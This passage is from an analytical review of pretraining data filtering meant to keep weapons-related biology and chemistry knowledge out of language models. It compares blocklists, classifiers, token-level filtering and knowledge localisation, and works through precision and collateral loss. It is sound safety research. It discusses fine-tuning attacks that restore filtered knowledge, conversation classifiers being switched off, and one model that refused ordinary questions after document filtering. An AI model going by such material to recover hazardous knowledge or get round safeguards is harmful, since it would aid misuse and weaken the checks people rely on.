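| Classifier review throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Without the answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. In a blog post on the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues write that their best filters brought WMDP scores down to "near-random chance", which fits the results without options much better than the multiple-choice results. They suspect that models can learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining margin.

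The team then tried to teach the models the filtered knowledge by training them further on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. All the models improved on WMDP, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model, which meets the team's definition of resistance.

For comparison, Deep Ignorance tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when the target subject comes up. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, but the same training left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged.

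O'Brien and colleagues caution that this protection is limited. An attack of 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, noting that the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

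Within these limits the benefit is real, and building and running both stages of the filter on the whole corpus added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Any loss of harmless text has to be weighed against a safeguard that, at least for knowledge, lasted longer than the alternatives. The team does not expect filtering to work equally well against tendencies such as toxicity.

### Precision on the test sets

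The team measured the blocklist's errors on two sets of labelled documents. The first contained the WMDP papers, their rewritten versions and documents from other fields. The second added the web documents that Llama had labelled. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper itself.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
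| WMDP papers and related documents | 58.3% | 98.0% | 53% |
| The same, with web documents added | 44.0% | 98.2% | 69% |

The calculation for the second set, assuming that the team used their test split of 10,809 target documents and 19,521 others, runs as follows:

- target documents flagged: 0.982 × 10,809 ≈ 10,616;
- all documents flagged: 10,616 ÷ 0.440 ≈ 24,116;
- other documents flagged: 24,116 − 10,616 = 13,500;
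- false positive rate: 13,500 ÷ 19,521 ≈ 69%.

The blocklist's 69% false positive rate is partly a result of how the team built the test set. The labelled data included web documents only if the blocklist had flagged them, so all 6,637 harmless ones counted as false positives. Without them, the rate is 53%. Both rates describe text that is mostly about biology, where the blocklist flagged at least half of the harmless documents. They don't apply to the web at large, where it flagged only 8.42% of all documents.

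The recall figure has a similar weakness. The blocklist had already caught all of the added web documents, so they could not be used to find misses. The 98% therefore comes from papers and rewritten papers in the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, although the team held these particular papers back when making the list. It is unknown how much target text the blocklist missed in forum posts or lecture notes. O'Brien and colleagues argue that recall must have been high enough, because the filtered models did so badly on WMDP.

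### Precision on the web

The team did not measure precision on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. But as the first section explained, precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by the removal rate, which was 8.42% in this experiment.

| Prevalence of target text | Highest possible precision | Most target documents among the 34.5 million removed |
|---|---|---|
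| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.4 million |
| 1% | 11.9% | 4.1 million |
| 5% | 59.4% | 20.5 million |

The paper's figures suggest which row is closest. Across the training, validation and test splits, Llama labelled 74,865 of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and classified 8,538 of them (11.4%) as target text. If those documents were a fair sample of everything flagged, the blocklist's precision on web documents was about 11%, and target text made up about 1% of the corpus.

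The classifier's results support the same conclusion. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or 11% of those the blocklist had flagged. This support is weaker than it looks because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels.

On this estimate, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining corpus were not target text, even by the experiment's broad definition. The true number could be somewhat lower or higher, since the paper does not describe how the team sampled the web documents and Llama's labels are uncertain. But the team instructed Llama to label doubtful cases as target text, so its errors probably made precision look higher than it was.

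The weak and strong filters both removed these 30 million documents because each used only the blocklist during pretraining.

### Twelve removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues did not release the discard set, but they printed twelve randomly chosen documents from it, two from each of six sources. The weak filter had removed all twelve from the annealing text, which means both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged them.

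Some were biomedical, including a short review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, a report on the rejection of transplanted lungs, and a Wikipedia article on combination antibiotics. Others had little or nothing to do with biology:

- a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the organisers called off because of COVID-19;
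- a news story about oil prices, which mentions fears that a new strain of the virus would reduce demand;
- a programmer's question about how to make software harder to reverse-engineer;
- a set of sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring.

None of the twelve documents appears useful for building a weapon, but twelve is too few to establish much. Even if a fifth of the discard set were useful for weapons, a simple random sample of twelve would contain no such document about 7% of the time. The twelve were also not a simple random sample. One source, a collection of synthetic science questions, contributed two of them but fewer than one in a thousand of the annealing documents.

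The team's standard for removal also covered more than text useful for weapons. They list discussions of drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the Wikipedia articles that the filter probably removed correctly. By that standard, removing the antibiotics article would be correct, though an outside reader might well call it a mistake.

The researchers read further samples and found patterns that twelve documents were too few to show. Non-technical writing about COVID was a common false positive on the web and in Wikipedia. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably removed by mistake. Deep Ignorance suggests that the classifier struggled with the translation exercises because it had learned only from English text.

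The team had tried to prevent the COVID errors by telling Llama, when they asked it for terms, to leave out words that the pandemic had made common, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus". Yet the published sample of the blocklist includes "coronaviruses". The later instruction to lean towards removing technical COVID text may have made the classifier less likely to correct such matches.

Much of what people wrote about sport, business and politics in 2020 and 2021 mentions the virus. A filter that treats such mentions as a sign of danger could leave gaps in a model's knowledge of those years on subjects unrelated to biology. Nobody has reported what share of pandemic-related text the filters removed, which would be the figure to compare with the 42% of African American English removed from C4.

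Scientific papers were by far the largest group among the removed annealing documents. The annealing text contained 31 million documents from Semantic Scholar, an index of research in all fields. If these made up only half of the 8.3 million documents that the strong filter removed from the annealing text, the filter removed 13% of the Semantic Scholar documents. The share of biomedical papers removed would be higher, because few papers on history or astronomy contain two of the listed terms.

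O'Brien and colleagues describe their look at the removed text as "a modest qualitative study" and acknowledge that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates".

### The claim of no lost ability

Deep Ignorance reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". This claim does not cover capabilities related to the target, and the filter's mistakes were concentrated in related text.

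To check for losses, the team divided MMLU into two parts. One contained high-school and college biology, which they describe as harmless knowledge that a model should keep. The other contained 53 non-biology subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these overlap heavily with the WMDP questions.

Leaving out virology and medical genetics is understandable, because a low virology score might only show that the filter worked as intended, and counting that as damage would be unfair. But collateral removal is also most likely to do harm in these subjects, because doctors and public-health workers need them. Without these subjects, the two parts can't show whether a filtered model knows less about vaccines or inherited disease.

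A model can easily do well on high-school biology after filtering, because the material appears in so many textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages that the model can learn it even if many of those pages are removed. Specialist knowledge is probably less well covered outside the removed text, as the PubMed experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests. MMLU includes medical subjects, such as clinical knowledge and professional medicine, but they are grouped into the 53-subject part, where results in law, history and mathematics would hide a loss in medicine.

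The full MMLU score is no more sensitive. If all 57 subjects counted equally, 20-point drops in both virology and medical genetics would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points.

The scores do show some loss under the strong filter. The strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU, and the blog post reports "slight regressions". The weakly filtered model scored only 0.1 points lower than the unfiltered one. In another of the paper's tables, however, it scored a full point lower (44.7 against 45.7).

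Differences this small are hard to interpret. The model trained with classifier review throughout had fewer documents removed than the weak filter's model, yet scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU. The extra biology text is unlikely to have lowered its score, so chance differences between training runs are probably about that large. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points may also be partly chance. The weak filter's apparent gain on the four general tests is also hard to interpret, because most of it came from a reading test on which the unfiltered model scored 47% in one table and 52% in the other.

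#### Replacing the removed text

In the annealing stage, the team replaced the documents that the weak filter removed to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

This was a sensible way to limit the damage, and it probably helped the weak filter's scores. The replacement documents used the vocabulary of the target papers, but the classifier did not group them with those papers, so many must have been general biology. A developer who applied the same filter but filled the gap with ordinary web pages might see a larger loss in biology.

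No published comparison separates the effect of how much text a filter removes from the effect of what replaces it. The strong and weak filters differ in both, so either difference could have caused the 1.6-point gap between the two models' MMLU scores.

### Is precision only an engineering problem?

The blocklist removed close to a tenth of the training data, much of it harmless, but most scores barely moved. In the blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say this made them think that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much.

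This is good evidence for a developer who cares mainly about general benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the effect on people who use the specialist text, because the benchmarks hardly test what the filter removed. The team released the models, so anyone could check this without training anything, by testing the filtered and unfiltered versions on MMLU's virology, genetics and medical questions.

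The 2025 version of "Deep Ignorance" calls better classification "a tractable engineering problem" and says that errors aren't inherent in filtering. It also warns that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. O'Brien and colleagues' ICLR version has a shorter discussion of limitations that doesn't include either statement, but an appendix still says that more precise filters are probably possible.

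The Deep Ignorance results give this view some support. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents throughout training, some of them went back into the corpus, and the model still scored about as low on WMDP as the one trained with the strong filter. Removing at least some of the blocklisted documents therefore added nothing to safety. The classifier stage required too little extra computation to justify skipping it.

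The filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. If the model trained on the remaining documents also scored near guessing on WMDP, most of the collateral removal in this experiment would have been avoidable. The team released that model, but their comparison of filters does not include its scores.

In an experiment added for ICLR, the team trained models further on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores, less than 2% of what the weak filter had removed from that stage. The models learned less about the WMDP questions from these documents than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers. This is partly because the questions came from those papers, but it also suggests that even the documents the classifier rated most dangerous contained relatively little of what the team wanted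 to keep out. They note that an attacker with the whole discard set would probably do better.

However, engineering can't settle what the filter should remove. O'Brien and colleagues say they used WMDP as their target and did not try to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. A better classifier would have kept the texts about the basketball tournament and oil prices. Whether it should also keep the article on combination antibiotics depends on how the people who label its training data define a hazard.

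## Anthropic's experiment with a classifier for weapons-related text

Chen and colleagues used a written definition of a hazard, which they call a constitution. Their study, which Anthropic published in August 2025, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company uses a constitution to build the classifiers that guard conversations with its models. Staff divide uses of a model into three categories: prohibited, relevant to weapons but possibly permissible, and clearly permissible. They use these categories to generate synthetic examples for training a language model to identify what to block. If pretraining documents were sorted the same way, most text on subjects close to weapons would presumably fall into the middle category.

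### Six ways to score a document

Chen and colleagues tried six methods by their own count. The methods fall into five groups, two of which had more than one version.

| Method | How it scores a document | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, rates the document | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, receives the constitution as an instruction and flags violations | High |
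| Holdout loss (two versions) | Two models try to predict the document, one of them specialised in harmful text; a much better prediction by the specialised model counts as a sign of harm | High |
| fastText | A simple classifier adds up learned weights for words and word pairs | Low |
| Named-entity match | A program looks up a list of sensitive names and measures how densely they occur | Lowest |

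The named-entity match is a blocklist, but unlike the one used on C4, it measures the density of listed names. One listed name in a long review article barely raises the score, so the method mostly avoids penalising documents for their length. Holdout loss needs only examples of harmful text, not rules. It probably has trouble with harmless text on related subjects, since a model specialised in weapons-related biology should also get better at predicting a paper on vaccines.

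Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution did best in testing, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second. The researchers chose the small one because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would cost too much. Training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model over it once, so scanning a corpus with a classifier as large as the model in training would add about a third to the computation. The corpora are also large, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text used for Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

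### Testing a filter on synthetic text

The researchers compared the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is very low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small classifier 0.94.

These scores are for text that a language model wrote for the test. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU and treated the answers as harmless documents. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the same model that does not refuse requests.

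A classifier can do well on this test by distinguishing ordinary science questions from WMDP questions. The test doesn't include the kinds of documents a web filter has to classify, such as a news story about an outbreak, a forum thread or a hospital's safety manual. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter made many of its mistakes on non-technical text about COVID. WMDP and MMLU also supplied the questions for the final test of the trained models, so the experiment used the same two benchmarks to define what the classifier should detect and to measure whether removing it had worked.

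Anthropic found a similar gap with another classifier, which monitors conversations about nuclear topics. It flagged some harmless discussions of current events, and Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas "that are difficult to capture in synthetic data".

Even if the synthetic documents had resembled real ones, the F1 score would not carry over to the web, where target text is much rarer. If half the test documents were harmful and the small classifier's precision and recall were both 94%, its precision in a corpus with 1% target text would be about 14%. Chen and colleagues could have achieved much higher precision by raising the threshold, but we can't tell from the F1 score whether they did.

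### The two-step filter

The researchers also tried adding a second classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the small one. This was practical because Sonnet had to read far fewer documents. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than the model trained without any filter, although Sonnet should have improved the filter, given its higher F1 score.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones used in the test. They add that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

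In a two-step filter, the second classifier normally reviews what the first has flagged, so it can only return documents to the corpus. If the filter worked this way, Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have returned most of the documents that mattered for the CBRN score. The small rise in that score above the unfiltered model's is probably due to chance.

The post doesn't discuss another possible explanation. Much of the text that helps a model answer WMDP questions is ordinary published science, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have correctly classified this text as not violating the constitution. If so, the two-step filter was more precise, and the small classifier lowered the WMDP score partly by removing ordinary science related to the hazardous material. Someone with access to the documents could test this by reading a sample of those that the small classifier flagged but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cleared.

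Whichever explanation is right, the synthetic test did not predict how well the filters worked. The researchers discovered this only because they also trained models. A developer who had looked only at the F1 scores would probably have chosen the two-step filter.

Adding the named-entity list to the small classifier had little effect. The combined filter removed documents that either tool flagged, but it was not consistently better than the classifier alone, so the researchers used only the small classifier.

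### The threshold trade-off curve

To choose a threshold, Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds, then plotted how much CBRN ability each model kept against how much of some useful ability it kept. The points for each filter form a curve. With a good filter, CBRN ability falls along the curve while useful ability stays near its original level.

For multiple-choice tests, the share of ability kept is

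relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filter − chance)

A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than chance. For prose and computer code, which have no right answers to count, the researchers divided the filtered model's perplexity by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the result from 2. A 1% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.99.

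Unlike the synthetic test, this method doesn't require anyone to label documents, but every point needs its own pretraining run. Each point also includes some chance variation. On mathematics, filtering seemed to hurt at some thresholds and help at others, probably because of noise.

The curves also show which subjects filtering harms first. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology, so the researchers used those subjects to compare their filters. This is what one would expect from the earlier toxicity filters.

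### A third of a small margin

The headline result comes from a threshold of 0.939. WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while guessing would score 25%:

- margin over chance without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points;
- margin over chance with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points;
- reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%.

The filtered model therefore got about three fewer questions right per hundred. Chen and colleagues give an error of ±0.4 points for each accuracy figure. If these are standard errors and independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%, so the effect is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing how the models performed, which tends to make the result at that threshold look slightly better than it would in a repeat experiment.

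The unfiltered model, which the post describes only as medium-sized, knew little of the material. It scored 33.7%, well below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. If some of the model's margin over chance came from such tricks, it would have kept that part after filtering, so the loss of actual knowledge may have been greater than a third. A larger model might also learn more from the harmful documents that the filter missed. The result therefore can't show how the filter would affect a model as capable as Anthropic's commercial ones.

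O'Brien has called the results similar to those of Deep Ignorance. Both teams lowered WMDP scores without a large loss on general tests, but the Deep Ignorance filters removed about half of the margin on multiple-choice questions, compared with a third in Anthropic's study. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that filtering can reduce dangerous capabilities "robustly", but only Deep Ignorance tested robustness to further training, which Chen and colleagues left to future work.

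### How large a loss could go unnoticed

At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of their five tests of harmless capabilities: prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They kept the number of documents equal by drawing replacements from a larger pool, so corpus size could not have caused or hidden a difference. Most developers could do the same only if they had spare text.

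"No significant drop" is reassuring only if the tests could detect a small drop. The benefit was 2.9 points, so a useful test would have to detect a loss of that size or smaller. The table gives the smallest drop that would be significant at the 95% level for tests of different lengths. It assumes accuracy of about 35% and independent errors between the two models.

| Questions in the test | Smallest significant drop |
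|---|---|
| 200 | 9.3 points |
| 750 | 4.8 points |
| 2,100 | 2.9 points |
| 14,000 | 1.1 points |

With a few hundred chemistry and biology questions, a loss larger than the measured benefit could fail to reach statistical significance. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would detect smaller losses. But even with a standard error of 0.4 points, as in the last row, the results could not rule out a loss more than a third as large as the benefit. Reporting the largest loss in chemistry and biology that the results could not rule out would be more informative.

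The perplexity tests average over even more material. If 1% of the prose concerned virology and filtering raised perplexity on that part by 50%, a severe loss, the overall prose score would fall only from 1 to 0.996.

Chemistry and biology questions from MMLU were still a sensible choice, because they are closer to the filter's target than the general tests are. But the researchers, like O'Brien and colleagues, reported no separate test of the specialist knowledge that a virologist or toxicologist would need.

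### Missing figures

Chen and colleagues did not report the removal rate, so outsiders can't calculate the maximum precision as they can for Deep Ignorance. As with the toxicity filters, the threshold alone can't replace the removal rate in this calculation. The post also gives no precision or recall for real documents, and no breakdown of the discarded documents by subject or source.

The only evidence about the removed text is a manual check, in which the researchers read samples of what the classifier had flagged and found that they matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. This suggests much higher precision than the roughly 11% estimated for the Deep Ignorance blocklist. The strength of this evidence depends on how many documents they read and how they picked them, but the post gives neither. If they read 20 random documents and all were harmful, precision was probably at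 least 86%. With 100, it would probably be at least 97%. If they read only the documents with the highest scores, the check is weak evidence about those just above the threshold, where most mistakes would be.

Errors in a pretraining filter are also harder to notice than errors in a chat classifier. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic calls false positives inevitable and plans to use complaints and other user feedback to reduce them. Scientists can complain when the classifier blocks their questions, but they will never find out that a pretraining filter dropped their papers from a corpus.

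### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's public documents describe its pretraining filters only in general terms. The system card for Claude Opus 4, released three months before the study, lists "deduplication and classification" among the data-cleaning methods. Anthropic's description for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, again refers to several cleaning and filtering methods. The summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content. None of the three mentions a CBRN filter or gives a removal rate.

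Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers that monitor conversations, vetting of users who are exempt from them, rewards for finding ways around them, and security for the model. The list doesn't include a pretraining filter, but Anthropic redacted one section of the report for public safety, so the company may still use one. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists much the same protections.

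Relying on classifiers that monitor conversations also has a drawback, because they can be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. A model that had never learned the material could have provided less of it, even with the classifiers off.

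In July 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* looked back on the study and called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer wanting to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory but not to the public would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes. The post proposed keeping such knowledge in removable parts of a single model, but Anthropic had not used this method in any production model and was unsure whether it ever would.

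Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or the proposed alternative to separate them cleanly. If so, a better classifier would improve the trade-off only up to a point. With a narrow filter, the model could still work out much of the removed material from general chemistry and biology, and a filter broad enough to prevent that would also remove much of those subjects.

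## Removing less: token-level filtering and other finer methods

The filters described so far make one decision per document. If a textbook chapter contains one hazardous paragraph, the developer has to drop the whole chapter or keep the paragraph. Even a perfect classifier would therefore remove some harmless text. The rest is lost to classifier errors, as when the Deep Ignorance filter removed an article about a basketball tournament that mentioned COVID-19.

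*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, gives an idea of how much text filters waste by removing whole documents. They ran a classifier for medical documents over FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. It flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Some of the rest are presumably connecting words, which teach a model little without the medical terms around them, so a finer filter would save less useful text than this suggests. Document-level filtering also leaves medical tokens in many of the documents it keeps. About 77% of all documents contained at least one token that a finer classifier labelled medical, though often very few.

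### Labelling and hiding single tokens

The word "virus" can be medical in one sentence and refer to software in the next, so a word list can't label it reliably. Rathi and Radford started instead from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 left. They labelled tokens by two rules:

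- a token is medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average);
- a token next to a medical one is also medical if it activates at least one of the features at all, and this rule repeats until no more tokens qualify.

The second rule is meant to catch phrases. In "insert the catheter", a keyword search would find only "catheter", but the spreading rule can label all three words.

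Labelling a whole corpus this way would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used a labelled sample to train a much smaller classifier, which uses the text on both sides of each token. The classifier's F1 score on web text was 0.894.

They then tried two ways of using the labels, masking and removal. In ordinary pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters after each prediction to make the right token more likely next time. Masking cancels this adjustment for medical tokens but leaves them visible, so the model can still use them to predict the words that follow and may learn something about medical terms by reading them. Removal cancels the adjustment too, but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This prevents the model from learning from the terms but leaves gaps in the sentences.

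The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their definition of medicine included clinical information, drugs, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics. It excluded public health and epidemiology, but they had no separate test for either. The models were supposed to keep biology, the neighbouring subject. Rathi and Radford also tested more distant subjects, using papers in physics, mathematics and philosophy, and exam questions from many fields.

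### Gains and losses against document filtering

In the comparison most relevant to collateral removal, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora from which either a token filter or a document filter had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Among models with the same loss on medical papers, those trained on token-filtered data consistently predicted biology papers better.

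Their largest figure concerns only medicine. They estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters. It would need less than 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used if the filter removed tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed whole documents. Both filters became more effective as models grew. The gap between the two estimates shows that token filtering is far more thorough, probably because it also finds medical passages in documents that a document filter keeps. These estimates don't measure how much biology the models lost. On exam questions, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left more distant subjects unaffected.

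The test on biology papers may understate the damage, because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the test papers with the same labelling method they had used to train the filter. If the method mistook a biological term for a medical one, the term would tend to be missing from both the training text and the test.

*DETER*, from the Swiss university EPFL, reports a separate comparison. The table shows how much each filter raised a model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filter. A larger number means the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability.

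| Parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

The token filter did roughly twice as much damage as the document filter to both medicine and biology. Under both filters, the damage to biology was between 24% and 35% of the damage to medicine. In the three smaller models, the token filter removed less text than the document filter, 15% of tokens compared with 20%, but still did more damage to biology.

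These results don't contradict those of Rathi and Radford. The EPFL researchers set the strength of the token filter to suit a comparison with a different method, and a document filter strong enough to damage knowledge of medicine as much might have harmed knowledge of biology more. But a developer who uses token filtering instead of document filtering to remove more of the target shouldn't expect less harm to neighbouring subjects.

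The measured damage also depends on the test. In the smallest EPFL model, the document filter raised the loss on biology papers 1.29 times as much as on medical papers, although medicine was the target. On the exam questions in the table, biology seemed to suffer only about a third as much as medicine. Perhaps such a model learns from medical web pages much of the technical biology that it needs for research papers but mostly not for exam questions.

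#### Answers from a filtered model

A filtered model may still answer questions about subjects it never learned. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. If a hazard filter removed a legitimate subject by mistake, users could get similarly wrong answers about it.

The type of filter also affected how well the researchers could train their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Document filtering can therefore make a model worse at handling questions unrelated to the removed text.

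### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the token labels at random to test how much labelling mistakes matter. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while further errors mattered less. To compensate for a poor classifier, they lowered the threshold so that it missed very little, which also removed more harmless text, and relied on a larger model to learn the neighbouring subjects from the remaining text. This suppressed medical knowledge well, but the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything else too.

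Random flips also differ from real filters' mistakes, which are concentrated in text close to the hazardous topic. A flip is as likely to mislabel a word about cathedrals as one about cells, so the experiment shows how labelling errors affect the safeguard but not how they affect the model's knowledge of biology.

Token filters, like document filters, lose precision when the target text is rare. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. If it erred equally often on medical and non-medical tokens, and only 1% of tokens were medical, only about 8% of the tokens it flagged would be medical. Medicine is common on educational web pages, so the problem was milder in this experiment than it would be for weapons-related text.

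However, each mistake removes less text. A token filter would probably have cut a few words about the virus from the basketball article and kept the unrelated text around them. It also needn't penalise long documents, because it can remove one suspicious passage without removing the pages around it. Documents on adjacent subjects, such as a paper on vaccines, would benefit less. The paper's technical terms are the tokens most likely to be mislabelled, and the sentences that remain would teach a model little about vaccines.

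Token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences worked almost as well as those trained on token labels, which makes the method more practical for subjects where detailed labels are scarce. Rathi and Radford print six short passages with their labels or scores, and they acknowledge that the labels are noisy. They don't break down the hidden tokens by subject, so readers can't tell from the paper which parts of biology lost the most.

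### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Knowledge localisation leaves the suspect text in the corpus. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the target subject, steers what the model learns from that text into it, and deletes that part after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) groups the method with filtering because both change pretraining to prevent a capability before deployment.

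Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of it on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved about 3% of one type of component in each layer and under 2% of another, and treated the text in three ways:

- articles labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved parameters;
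- a random tenth of the other articles trained the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them;
- the remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The method mainly defends against missed target text, which a filter would leave in the training data for the model to learn from in full. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to adjust them too, so deleting these parameters removes much of what the model learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. After deletion, the model retained only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

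The method does not directly protect harmless text that is wrongly labelled. If the classifier marks a vaccine article as hazardous, the article trains only the reserved parameters, and what the model learned from it is lost when those parameters are removed. The method can still help harmless text indirectly. Because missed hazardous documents do less harm, a developer can set a higher threshold, which flags fewer harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues varied the false positive rate in the bilingual test, but English and Spanish stories are easy to tell apart, so the test included nothing comparable to harmless text on topics adjacent to hazardous ones.

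#### A narrow filter and a broad one

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare localisation with two document filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because they contain some biology. The table expresses each model's loss as a computation penalty. A penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation, and a negative penalty means the model improved.

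| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Localisation | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter reduced knowledge of biology hardly more than the weak filter did, but it reduced knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science far more. Localisation removed the most biology knowledge, and it preserved the neighbouring subjects better than the strict filter but much worse than the weak one. General knowledge improved under both filters because additional general text replaced the removed articles.

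Shilov and colleagues emphasise that localisation gave the best trade-off during training, leaving the model knowing less biology at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. That matters if even a little of the target knowledge is dangerous. But for someone who wants to preserve medicine and chemistry, the weak filter looks best in the finished models.

The weak filter's 7% penalty has a different cause from the losses discussed so far. This filter kept the articles on neighbouring subjects, yet the model still became worse at them. Shilov and colleagues explain that removing biology inherently harms related fields, and expect the effect to be larger with a perfect filter. This loss would remain even if a filter removed all the target text and nothing else, so filtering smaller units of text can't prevent it.

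The weak filter's good result may not hold for weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues caution that loss is only a proxy for ability, and that larger models may learn a lot from a few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from existing research that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science, but not when it removes only niche scientific topics. If that holds generally, a developer who narrows the target to spare adjacent text may lose much of the protection. The same paper lists as an open question whether filtering one field has substantial unintended effects on others.

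Of the methods in this section, localisation has the clearest published measurement of loss in neighbouring subjects. But the 38% is an average over three broad fields, labelled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so we can't tell from it whether the loss was greater in immunology than in, say, dentistry.

#### Removable modules

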